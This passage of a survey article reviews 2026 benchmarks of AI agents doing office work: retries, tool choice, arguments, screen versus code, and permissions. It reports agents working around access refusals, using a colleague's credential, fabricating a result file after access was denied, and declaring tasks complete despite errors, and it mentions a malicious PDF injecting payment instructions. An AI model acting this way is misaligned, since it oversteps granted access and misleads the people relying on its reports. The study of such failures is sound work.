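The simulated services also didn't enforce any wait, so the second call succeeded immediately, which suited agents that had no clock. A real service that counts requests per minute might refuse the second call too, so it is better for the harness to handle the waiting, as in Gupta's tests.

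The failures in the experiment also disappear after the right repair, whereas many real ones don't. For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues used an AI model to classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 MCP projects on GitHub. In the mix of faults they drew from these reports, 91.3% were permanent, meaning they recurred on every call until someone fixed them. When the researchers injected this mix into tasks for two of OpenAI's open-weight models, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. The true share of permanent faults is probably lower, because people are more likely to report faults that keep happening, and the researchers treat their mix as a stress test.

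### When repeating a call does damage

A rate-limited call is normally safe to repeat because the service rejected it before doing anything. A call that timed out may have gone through, so repeating it could duplicate the action. That is harmless if the invoice agent emails the colleague twice, but harmful if it repeats a payment.

When a call times out and a lookup then finds no trace of it, the call may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without showing up yet (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026, *RetryBench*). A retry is right in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two. One protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, a label the client attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat and avoid acting twice.

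Liu and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a valid key and, in some trials, mentioned a second, invalid one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key in 40 of 40 trials whatever the wording. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it said "Candidate recovery key". Luna's errors seem to come from trusting the label.

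Telling the agent which call to repeat therefore works well for rate limits but is risky for timeouts. Woo and colleagues likewise recommend their retry guidance only for calls that read data, calls that have the same effect however often they run, and calls that the service protects against duplicates.

### When stopping is the right response

Xu and Wu's grader counts every stop as a failure, including stops that most companies would want. They note that an agent told only the cause of a 403 or 429 error is following the ordinary reading of those codes when it stops. *PALADIN* (2025), a method for training agents to deal with tool failures, includes a catalogue that recommends waiting and retrying after a 429 (rate limit), but ending the task with a report after a 403 (refusal). Kraishan reports that the training raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%.

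OpenAI also wants its models to respect a refusal. One evaluation in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave models simulated office tasks with barriers such as access-denied errors. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Sol was also much better than Astra at recovering an expired login after the terminal command (57% against 6%). The two tests differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the same persistence may both help an agent log in again and lead it to work around a refusal.

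Some of those workarounds are serious. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) gave coding agents a credential that the service rejected and left a colleague's valid one in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. Woo and colleagues ran a coding agent on tasks that required data from a service that refused access. In five of 12 runs, the agent still wrote a result file, whose contents it must have made up. With their guidance on, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file.

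The ticket scenario is different because the user had already supplied the login. Logging in again gives the agent no access beyond what the user had granted, so stopping there is a failure. OpenAI's guide suggests prompts that make Astra persist unless an action is clearly destructive or irreversible. These might help in such cases, though the guide reports no results for expired logins. When a service withholds a permission, the agent should normally stop and report it, but a grader that checks only the end state gives no credit for that. Gupta's GitLab test likewise counts a run as unsuccessful when the agent loses a permission the task needs, although Gupta acknowledges that stopping and reporting the refusal may be appropriate.

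## Finding and calling the right tool

Once the invoice agent can use the accounting service, it still has to call the right function with the right inputs at each step. Someone has to connect the service's tools to the agent's harness. The agent then has to pick a tool from the list, learn from its description what it does, fill in its arguments (the inputs it expects), send the call in a form the harness can run, and read the reply correctly. Tests published by four research groups in 2026 show agents failing at each of these points. The agents in these tests don't have to log in themselves, so the failures come after access.

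### When the agent doesn't have the tool

A harness usually puts the name, description and argument list of every connected tool into the text the model reads. If nobody has connected a tool, the agent can't call it and should stop or pass the work to someone who has the tool.

*ENTERPRISEOPS-GYM* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of whether agents stop when they can't or shouldn't complete a task. Most of the researchers work at ServiceNow, which makes software for IT and customer support. They built mock services for email, calendars, file storage, team chat, IT support, customer service and human resources, with 512 tools and 164 database tables. Specialists wrote 1,150 tasks for these services, 30 of which are deliberately impossible. Some of the 30 need a tool that is missing, while others would break a company rule or depend on something unavailable, such as an inactive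 user. An agent passes by declining the request and leaving no unwanted changes in the records. The best of the 14 models did so 53.9% of the time. The researchers don't give a separate figure for missing tools, and 30 tasks is a small sample, but the results show that agents often continue when they should stop.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, tested whether agents pass work to one another. Their simulated company has 11 agents in six departments, each with its own tools and credentials, so an HR agent has to ask the IT agent to update an IT incident. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the 300 tasks.

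Many of the failures happened when one agent handed work to another. In one run, an agent asked the knowledge-base specialist to write an article but left out the text. The specialist asked for it, but the first agent's run ended before it replied. In another, a developer agent asked the testing agent to edit a file on a branch (a separate working copy of the code) that didn't exist yet. The developer created the branch afterwards but never repeated the request. Both agents had the tools for their own part of the job.

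### Picking a tool from a list

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find tools on real MCP servers. It uses 36 servers, including Slack, Notion, Airtable and Google Workspace, with 220 tools in total. Each of its 1,000 tasks gives the agent 6 to 37 tools, of which it needs 2 to 8. The rest are distractors chosen because they look plausible. The request never names a tool or service.

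One task asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, and for the date and location type of the company's campaign with the highest engagement rate. The agent needs tools to search research papers, search Notion, and query a Notion database. It also has nine distractor tools. One retrieves a Notion database and sounds almost the same as the tool that queries one. Another searches Slack messages, where a colleague could easily have mentioned a campaign. The agent could also go wrong because three campaigns tie for the highest rate.

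Meta's Muse Spark had the highest pass rate, at 82.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 78.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 40.2%. The 20 models failed about 6,900 of 20,000 runs. An AI judge attributed 9% of these failures, or roughly 3% of all runs, to choosing a tool that couldn't answer the question when a suitable one was available. Some models didn't look for a tool at all. OpenAI's o3 Pro answered from memory in 40% of its failed runs, although every task needed outside information.

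The ServiceNow study also found that giving agents unneeded tools did little harm. Malay and colleagues normally gave each agent only the tools its task required, as if a perfect search had already picked them out. In one experiment they added 5, 10 or 15 other tools, chosen because they looked the most relevant. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose by 0.1, 2.4 and 0.6 percentage points respectively, and it wrote 4% to 9% more text. Malay and colleagues conclude that finding tools is not the main bottleneck.

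I think that is probably right for lists of this length, but the experiment is weaker than it looks.

Without any distractors, Sonnet passed only about 31% of the tasks. If the extra tools had made one in twenty of its successful runs fail, its success rate would have fallen by about 1.5 points, and the figures had already moved by more than that in the wrong direction. Neither study tested very long tool lists. No agent in *MCP-Atlas* had more than 37 tools, whereas the IT support service alone has 93 in the ServiceNow study, and a company might connect a dozen services.

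### What a description adds

Once an agent has picked a tool, it needs to know what the tool does and what input it expects. Models know a lot about popular services from their training data, so it is hard to tell how much they rely on documentation. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) measured this in *Agent-Diff* by giving agents the same tasks with and without documentation.

The researchers built replicas of Slack, the file-storage service Box, the project tracker Linear, and Google Calendar. Nine models worked on 224 tasks, such as deleting a misfiled document and tagging the correct copy. The agents sent web requests from short scripts instead of using MCP tools, so they had to choose an endpoint (the web address of one function) rather than a tool. The researchers compared every record before and after each run, and a run failed if the agent missed a required change or made a change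 that wasn't required.

Without documentation, agents knew only the service's name and address and had to discover its functions by trial and error. DeepSeek-V3.2 still passed 76% of the tasks, and the weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, passed 29%. Adding the right service's documentation raised the pass rate by an average of 7.0 points. The gain was 14.0 points for Box, 8.4 for Calendar and 6.3 for Linear, but only 0.5 for Slack. On a second measure, which gives partial credit and counts long tasks more heavily, the gain was 2.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Pysklo and colleagues suggest that documentation helps agents finish simple tasks but adds less on complex ones.

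Most of the gain from documentation on Box tasks came from those involving hubs, a feature that collects files from different folders in a shared space. Box introduced hubs in July 2025, after most of the models had finished training. Documentation raised the partial-credit score by 19.0 points on the 13 hub tasks and by 3.4 points on the other 35 Box tasks. The two best models gained about 31 points on hub tasks and nothing on the others.

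Claude Haiku 4.5's attempts at one task show how missing documentation leads to failure. The agent had to create a hub and add the files from a folder. Without documentation, it found the folder and its files, then tried to use collections, an older Box feature. That request returned an empty reply, and a list of the collections showed only "Favorites", but the agent reported that the task was complete. With the documentation, it created the hub, found the folder, added every file and checked the result.

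A company's internal software is probably more like hubs than like Slack, because no model has seen its documentation in training. But adding more text doesn't always help. Giving agents the documentation for all four services at once raised the average pass rate by about as much as before, but several models did worse on Linear, where GPT-OSS-120B's partial-credit score fell by 14.9 points.

### Arguments with the right form and the wrong meaning

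Each tool's definition lists the names and types of its arguments, and sometimes the allowed values. Software can check that an amount is a number or that a status is on the list, but not that the status is right for the record. In the traces that Yu and colleagues examined, many agents chose the right tool and sent a call that the service accepted, but the resulting record was wrong.

| What the task required | What the agent did | Result in the record |
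|---|---|---|
| Link an article to an incident as "applied" | Sent the value under the name "link_type" instead of "used_as" | "suggested", the default |
| Create an incident in the category "software" | Did not set the category | "inquiry-help", the default |
| Assign an HR case to Helen Zhou | Made up a user ID for her | The assignee did not change |
| Create an HR task with the status "ready" | Set the status to "draft" | "draft" |

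Defaults caused the first two errors. The service ignored an argument it didn't recognise, or accepted a call with one missing, and filled in its own value without returning an error message. If the server had rejected unknown arguments and required the important ones, both errors would have been visible. Agents can often fix visible errors like these without help, as Xu and Wu found.

The correct value can also depend on a rule that appears nowhere in the tool's description. Malay and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to attach an article to a customer's case. Company policy required the label "suggested" for any article found by automated search, but the agent chose "resolution". The tool and the field are nearly the same as in the first row of the table, but here "suggested" was the right answer. The tools are similar because Yu and colleagues based theirs partly on the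 ServiceNow set, so the two studies are not independent evidence about how often agents make this kind of mistake.

Some errors come from misreading the request. One task mentioned Alice Carter and Bob Davis, then asked for an incident with "the former" as the caller. GPT-5.4 searched the staff directory for a person called Former Former and found nobody. The first part of the task failed, and so did the two parts that depended on it. The request was unusually stiffly worded, and a real manager would probably have used Alice's name.

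Pysklo and colleagues count these errors, which Yu and colleagues don't. They had an AI model label 3,955 runs, some with documentation and some without, and a run could have several labels. The model found wrong or invented arguments in 43.3% of runs and a wrong choice of endpoint in 10.3%. Choosing the wrong endpoint was more serious, since no run with that error passed. An agent that uses a wrong argument can look up the right value and try again, and for eight of the nine models, runs in which the agent did this scored higher.

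### Sending the call and reading the reply

An agent can choose the right tool and still fail if the harness can't run its call. MiniMax-M2.7 sometimes wrote a tool call as ordinary text, so the harness treated it as part of the message and ran nothing. Some small models stopped after reading the list of tools, or wrote arguments the software couldn't parse. In Yu and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-9B completed none of the 200 tasks that required changing records, though it passed 23% of the 100 approval tasks, in which agents only read documents and make a decision.

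The agent also has to work out what a tool's reply means. In one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to update the incident INC_051. That was the incident's internal ID, but the agent entered it into a tool that searches by ticket number. The search found nothing, so the agent concluded that the incident didn't exist and created a new one, INC_101. It then continued with the task, and other agents updated an HR case, sent an email and scheduled a meeting, all referring to the wrong incident. Yu and colleagues saw several models create a new record this way after a failed search.

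A search that succeeds can mislead an agent too. In one of the ServiceNow tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to draft an article about a failed VPN connection that an employee, Kenji Tanaka, had resolved, and link it to the incident, INC0000004. Two organisations in the database had an incident with that number, and the search tool returned only the first, which was about a different network problem, was still open, and was assigned to someone else. The agent accepted it anyway. Searching by status and assignee would have found the right incident. The agent also published the article because the tool did so by default, although both the request and the company's policy called for a draft.

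The same thing could easily happen with invoices. Two suppliers may both have an invoice numbered 1042, and an agent that searches by number alone may compare the PDF with the wrong supplier's record. Every tool call would succeed, but the spreadsheet would show a false mismatch.

### How often each kind of failure occurs

Bandi and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of the causes of failure. An AI judge compared the agent's actions in each failed run with a known correct solution and chose one main cause from a list of eleven.

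| Main cause | Share of failures | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before completing every step | 18.7% | Cognitive |
| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% | Cognitive |
| Combined correct results wrongly | 12.0% | Cognitive |
| Used no tool | 10.5% | Tool call |
| Did not recover from a tool's error | 10.3% | Tool call |
| Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% | Tool call |
| Misread a tool's reply | 7.6% | Cognitive |
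| Called the right tool with wrong arguments | 6.9% | Tool call |
| Stated a fact that no tool had returned | 4.1% | Cognitive |
| Reasoned wrongly from correct data | 4.1% | Cognitive |
| Ignored a condition in the request | 1.7% | Cognitive |

By this count, 36.7% of failures are tool-call failures and 63.3% are cognitive. The boundary is debatable. Misreading a tool's reply is part of using the tool, and counting it as a tool-call failure would raise that share to 44.3%. An agent that stops early has often left out a call it needed to make, so stopping early could count as either type. The judge also had to choose a single cause for each failure, even when an early mistake led to a later one.

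The shares also don't show how widely the rate of tool-call failures varies between models. Muse Spark failed 17.8% of the tasks, and 27.1% of those failures came from tool calls, so about 5% of its runs failed this way. The same calculation gives 32% for o3 Pro.

Newer models seem to be better at choosing tools but not at filling in the arguments. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong tool in about 27 of its 1,000 runs and Opus 4.7 in about 4. Wrong arguments were the main cause of failure in about 21 runs for Opus 4.6 and 25 for Opus 4.7. Among OpenAI's models, wrong choices fell from about 29 runs for GPT-5.4 to 10 for GPT-5.5, while wrong arguments rose from about 18 to 29. These numbers are small and the judge's labels are uncertain, but both companies' models changed in the same direction.

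The 6.9% for wrong arguments is far lower than the 43.3% that Pysklo and colleagues found. Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. Pysklo and colleagues included every run with such an error, even if the agent corrected it and passed, while Bandi and colleagues counted only failed runs in which the wrong argument was the main cause. Half of Pysklo and colleagues' runs also had no documentation, while Bandi and colleagues' agents always had the tools' descriptions.

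*MCP-Atlas* also grades more leniently than an accounts department would. Its tasks are questions, and the grader checks only the final answer, comparing it with a list of expected facts. A number within 5% of the correct one usually counts as a match, so an agent that reported an invoice of 1,000 euros as 1,040 could still get full credit. An agent needs 75% of the credit to pass. Raising that threshold to 90% lowers Muse Spark's pass rate from 82.2% to 71.2% and GPT-5.5's from 75.3% to 56.4%.

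### What a written plan changes

The agents in the ServiceNow study had the right tools and still failed most tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall success rate, 37.4%, when the results came out in March 2026. It passed 51.9% of the email tasks but only 23.8% of the IT support tasks. Grading was strict, since the final records had to meet every condition set for a task, 5.3 on average. The researchers had also tried draft tasks on leading models and discarded the trivial ones, which lowers the scores. Newer models very likely do better. On *MCP-Atlas*, for example, the pass rate rose from 69.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 79.1% for Opus 4.7.

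To find out what was holding the agents back, Malay and colleagues tested them in the three hardest single-service areas with no plan, with a plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and with a step-by-step plan by the specialist who wrote the task. The specialists' plans explain each action in terms of the request, the company's policies and the available tools. The table gives the success rates for the three conditions in the order above.

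| Model | Customer service | IT support | Human resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 7.1%, 19.6%, 42.2% | 12.2%, 18.1%, 29.1% | 8.2%, 17.2%, 34.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.4%, 15.2%, 33.9% | 6.7%, 11.7%, 20.9% | 7.6%, 17.9%, 33.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.8%, 16.8%, 37.2% | 5.6%, 12.2%, 23.3% | 7.1%, 19.6%, 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7%, 27.4%, 55.7% | 17.6%, 22.2%, 33.3% | 21.6%, 30.4%, 56.5% |

Malay and colleagues found that the specialists' plans raised the three weaker models' success rates by 14 to 35 points and Sonnet's by 16 to 39. Plans written by Claude helped much less, and splitting the task among several agents made Sonnet slightly worse in customer service and human resources. The researchers conclude that planning, rather than tool use, is the main bottleneck.

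One trace shows what planning means here. A user asked an agent to link a relevant article to a customer's case and assign the case to Joanne Simpson in a "Case Management" group. The only relevant article had been retired, so the agent had to republish it first. The group didn't exist, so the agent had to create it and add Simpson. Company policy also required the agent to set the case to "pending" after linking an article. The agent did everything except this last step, which a plan would have listed, and so it failed the task. It already had the tools and arguments it needed. Much of the difficulty lies in turning company rules into a complete list of actions.

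The experiment doesn't separate planning from tool use as cleanly as the conclusion suggests. A plan that explains each action in terms of the available tools also helps the agent choose among them, and a plan that cites the policy on article labels helps the agent fill in an argument. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from reducing the tool-use problems described earlier in this section.

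Most failures also remained when Sonnet had a specialist's plan. It still failed 44% of the customer service tasks, 67% of the IT support tasks and 44% of the human resources tasks. The plan removed about 47% of its failures in customer service, 19% in IT support and 45% in human resources. Since Sonnet failed so many IT support tasks even with the right tools and a plan, carrying out the steps must be a large part of the problem there.

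The experiment also cannot show whether planning or access matters more. Every agent had a working connection and the right tools from the start, so no run could fail because of an expired login or an unconnected service. The gain measures how much a good plan helps an agent that already has access.

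## Working through code or through the screen

Some services offer an agent no tools, and others offer tools that lack a function the task needs. The agent can then write code that works on the service's files or records, or use the screen as a person would. The screen works for almost any software, but according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the effect of a click depends on the page layout, the window in front, the timing, and whether a notification has just appeared.

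### One cell, two routes

Artificial Analysis illustrates its office test with a small spreadsheet of supplies. The agent's task is to enter the June total in cell C5 and save the file. The June column contains 130, 52 and 18, so the correct total is 200.

| Stage | Through the screen | Through code |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The agent gets a screenshot and reads the numbers from the picture | A script opens the file and prints the exact cell values |
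| Act | The agent clicks a point on the screen, types 200 and presses Enter | The script writes 200 into C5 |
| Save | Excel for the web saves to OneDrive and shows "Saved" | The script writes the file to the sandbox, and a further call uploads it if it belongs on a shared drive |
| Check | The agent looks at another screenshot | The script reopens the file and prints C5 |

To work with records inside a service, such as bills in an accounting system, the code sends web requests to the service's API (its interface for programs) instead of opening a file. Those requests need an access token or key, so the agent still has to log in when it works through code.

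An agent that works through the screen usually costs more to run than one that works through code, because it takes many small steps and has to process new views of the page along the way. Some agents can also use an accessibility tree, a text outline of the buttons and fields on a page, but those in the office test got only screenshots. Excel for the web draws much of its interface as a picture, so an agent couldn't have found the numbers in the page's source anyway.

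### Office files in the browser

Artificial Analysis meant its 52 tasks to rank models, but the best models' scores were too close together. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. The agents edited real files in a OneDrive folder, usually with a limit of 120 turns, and a program then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit. Two tasks that involve following a drawn line account for all the points Opus lost and more than 80% of those the other three lost. On the remaining 50 tasks, all four scored at least 99.5%.

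The testers then took away the browser and gave the models tools to run code and view images. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, and an attempt by Opus cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On 25 longer banking tasks, with a median of ten source files each, code cost about 80% less for Terra and 90% less for GPT-6 Luna. The comparison favours code somewhat, because those agents received the files directly and had no OneDrive folder to deal with. But some briefs named actions in the Office interface, such as Cut (Ctrl+X), and the testers left these unchanged for the code runs.

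Misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. Clicking is no longer the main problem, and five of the models, including Terra and Opus, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. A script that reads a cell gets the exact value, but a scanned invoice has to be read as a picture whether the agent works through code or through the screen.

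The agents rarely noticed these errors. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt, so trying again was of limited help. Reading the saved file back with a script would probably catch more of these errors than looking at the same screen again.

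### Free code and ready-made commands

An agent can only reach the records in a business system through whatever the system exposes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of reaching them, using 729 tasks on ServiceNow's platform, GitLab and the open-source business system ERPNext. One agent had the tools of a public MCP server, one had a browser, and one had a terminal from which it could send any request to the system's API. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task.

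| Model | MCP tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

For three of the four models, the browser and the terminal were about equally successful, but the browser cost roughly two to six times as much. With Gemini, the terminal was clearly more successful, and the browser cost nearly eight times as much. The MCP agents did far worse because their tools were incomplete. One agent that was asked to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead. When the researchers gave an agent a single general tool that could send any API request, most of the gap closed. The weakness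 therefore lies in these particular servers, which the researchers used unmodified, and not in MCP itself.

Working through code has limits too. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, and the terminal agent found what looked like the right address for this. The service returned a success code, but nothing changed, because the feature depends on cookies in the browser session. The browser agent switched users in two clicks.

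On the ServiceNow tasks, Sonnet solved 55 through the terminal that it failed through the browser, and 51 through the browser that it failed through the terminal. Choosing the right route for every task would have given a completion rate of 89.1%. When Sonnet had both routes, it completed 72.1%, slightly fewer than with either alone, and often took 30 to 50 browser actions to filter a list, which can be done with a few API calls. Opus 4.6 chose better and completed 83.0% with both routes, compared with 79.1% with the terminal alone.

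Agents do better working through the screen than through a limited set of commands. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, tested both approaches on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. Screen agents could only click and type. Command-line agents could only use a packaged set of commands for each application and were not allowed to edit files directly. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent completed 48.2%. The packaged commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks used to grade the tasks. After the researchers had the missing functions added, the command-line agent reached 69.3%, but this is an upper bound because the additions drew on knowledge of what the checks looked for.

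Spreadsheets were an exception. The screen agent completed 61.1% of those tasks, while the command-line agent completed 47.2% before the repairs and 41.7% after them. That drop may be noise, because each kind of work had only about 37 tasks on average. The screen agent's lead looks more solid. It seems to conflict with the office test, where agents did better working through code, but the results probably differ because agents in the office test could write any script they wanted.

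Code is also faster. In *OpenComputer* (2026), on 343 tasks that suit both routes, a command-line agent averaged 141 seconds, compared with 288 for GPT-5.4 and 622 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 working through the screen, although both screen agents completed more tasks. The difference in success may be shrinking as models improve. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) found the two routes within four points of each other on four kinds of task, but these tasks, such as navigating a 3D building, were very different from office work.

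### SaaS-Bench

Agents working through the screen did much worse in a test from May 2026. For *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) installed 23 open-source web applications, including accounting, HR and customer-record systems, and filled them with realistic data. They drafted tasks with an AI model, and expert reviewers rejected more than half, leaving 106. Of these, 99 involve at least two applications, and most take more than 100 steps.

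The agents received the task, the web addresses and working login details. They saw a screenshot and the structure of the page, and could act only through the browser, apart from keeping notes and files in a working folder. Each task has a list of weighted checkpoints, such as "the bill exists with the right date". The partial score is the weighted share of checkpoints passed, and a task counts as complete only if all of them pass.

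Claude Opus 4.7 had the best partial score, 43.9%, and completed four of the 106 tasks (3.8%). GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 43.8% but completed only two tasks. Four of the 14 models completed none. Taking more steps didn't help much. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 324 steps per task and scored 23.3%, while Opus 4.7 averaged 175 steps.

Most failed checkpoints were classed as "entity missing", meaning the record, file or ticket that the checker looked for wasn't there. Wrong values and wrong statuses were less common. Shi and colleagues conclude that agents often fail to reach or attempt an operation, rather than doing it imprecisely. The agents' mistakes along the way varied with the work. In long product and media lists they got lost searching and scrolling, in project-management software they kept clicking controls that did nothing, and in dense healthcare forms they confused fields.

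One case that Shi and colleagues describe suggests that "missing" can also cover work that an agent did but recorded incorrectly. An agent had to set up a company, Arcturus Digital, as a customer in an accounting application and then record two invoices and a payment. It entered the contact's first and last name as well as the company name, and the application created an individual customer called Elena Vasquez. The agent attached the financial records to her. A balance report showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000, so the agent moved on. The checker searched for the company and found neither the customer nor the invoices, so the agent lost 10 of the task's 33 points for one mistake in the customer type.

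The average score also fell as tasks grew. It dropped with each added application, up to three. It fell from 65% on tasks with at most six checkpoints to 27% on those with 18 or more, and from about 53% on the simplest tasks to under 20% on those with the longest runs. Within a task, every model passed fewer of the late checkpoints than of the early ones.

Results varied a lot between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried one HR task three times and scored 0%, 21% and 68%. Taking the best of three attempts raised the partial scores of four models by about eight points. These failures recur less consistently than the misread values in the office test, so a second attempt helps more here.

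### Why the two scores are so far apart

The office test's average score of 98% should be compared with SaaS-Bench's average partial score of 43.9%, not its completion rate of 3.8%. The choice of scoring rule therefore explains about 40 points of the apparent gap. The rule hardly matters in the office test, because Opus 5.5 lost points on only two tasks and would still complete about 50 of 52 under strict grading. It matters on long tasks with many checkpoints. In SaaS-Bench, an agent that handled an expense claim in three applications earned 16 of 20 points, but the task still counted as failed. One of its two failed checks was a bill dated 19 March instead of 20 March. The agent had noticed the wrong date and tried to correct it, but didn't verify that the correction had worked.

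Another difference is that SaaS-Bench tested none of the four models that lead the office test. But Bechard and colleagues ran four of the office test's models through a browser on tasks that each involve a single system. Both studies in the next table count only fully completed tasks.

| Model | Single-system tasks completed | SaaS-Bench tasks completed | SaaS-Bench partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
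| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | 0.9% | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | 3.8% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

With the model, the route and strict grading held nearly constant, the completion rate falls from around 70% or 80% to almost nothing. GPT-5.4 even had a higher reasoning setting in SaaS-Bench. Evidently these models could use a web application and failed because of something about the longer tasks.

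Newer models also do better on long tasks, though how much better they do on SaaS-Bench itself is a guess. The closest evidence comes from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a test with 108 long tasks on websites and in desktop programs, most of which take a person over an hour. According to Epoch AI, a task counts as complete only if all of its checkpoints pass, about 27 on average. Steel, which collects benchmark results, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 with a partial score of 77.7% and 44.3% of tasks completed. If progress on SaaS-Bench has been similar, its spring results are well out of date.

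Newer models haven't closed the gap, however. OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra, the model that scored 98% on the office tasks. This must be a partial score, because OpenAI's 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol is far above the 27% of tasks that Sol completed in Snorkel AI's own run. Astra therefore scores about 25 points lower on long workflows than on short Office tasks, even with partial credit on both. The reasoning settings and harnesses may differ, but probably not by enough to explain the whole drop. Long projects are also hard under strict grading. The Decoder reports in *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* that Claude Fable 5, the leading model on a test of multi-week projects, meets every criterion on only 3% of them. The banking tasks in the office study are based on a scenario from that test.

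Login probably explains little. SaaS-Bench agents had to sign in to each application themselves, but they had valid passwords and the software was self-hosted, so phone codes and anti-bot pages were unlikely. The failures that Shi and colleagues describe happen after sign-in. However, each additional application requires another login, which could explain some of the drop from one application to three.

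It is harder to tell which feature of the long tasks lowers scores. In SaaS-Bench, tasks with more applications also tend to have longer runs and more checkpoints, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. They measure length from Opus 4.6's runs, so a task on which that agent got stuck and repeated the same clicks counts as long. Some of the link between length and low scores therefore arises because trouble with a task makes the run longer. Separating the causes would require comparing tasks of equal length with equally many checkpoints, some within one application and some spread over three.

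## What wider access gains and what it risks

Agents complete more office work when they can reach more of the software. Bechard and colleagues found that agents free to send any request to a business system completed about twice as many tasks as agents limited to a public set of MCP tools. But a company can deliberately restrict its agent by giving it narrow scopes, requiring a person to approve certain actions, and issuing tokens that expire quickly. These measures can prevent mistakes and attacks, but they can also keep the agent from finishing its work.

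### The case for narrow permissions

Security engineers follow a rule called least privilege, which says a program should get only the permissions its job needs. *Least-privilege access* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule to 1975 and reports a Microsoft finding that organisations use under 5% of the cloud permissions they grant. An attacker who takes over an account can use all its permissions, including the ones its owner never uses.

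Trent (2026), in *Practical Zero-Trust Controls for Production AI Agents*, applies the rule to agents. Each agent should have its own identity, with separate permissions for reading and sending mail. A person should approve, or at least be notified of, any change outside the agent's workspace. Companies should replace secrets often, because a long-lived one is the fastest route to permanent access. Under these rules, the invoice agent could read the drive and the accounting records, write to one folder, and send its email after approval. It could not pay anyone, even if a malicious PDF contained instructions to do so.

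Models don't reliably limit themselves to the tools a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested whether agents use a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Many did, and more often after a temporary tool failure, when prompt instructions helped only a little. That is a reason to enforce the limits outside the model. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) argues that an agent should get a high-risk tool only when the task needs it and someone has authorised it.

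Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and that only 49% can audit every action.

### The case against constant approval

Anthropic makes the opposing case from experience with its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. A sandbox is safe, but someone has to configure each new capability. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user who must approve every action can't start a large task and walk away.

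In Claude Code's auto mode, software checks the agent's actions before they run and decides for the user whether to allow them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and automatic review matched or beat manual review on every measure tested. Business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although the teams that adopted it may have been more productive anyway.

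Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic classifier caught 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers missed most of the commands even when fresh.

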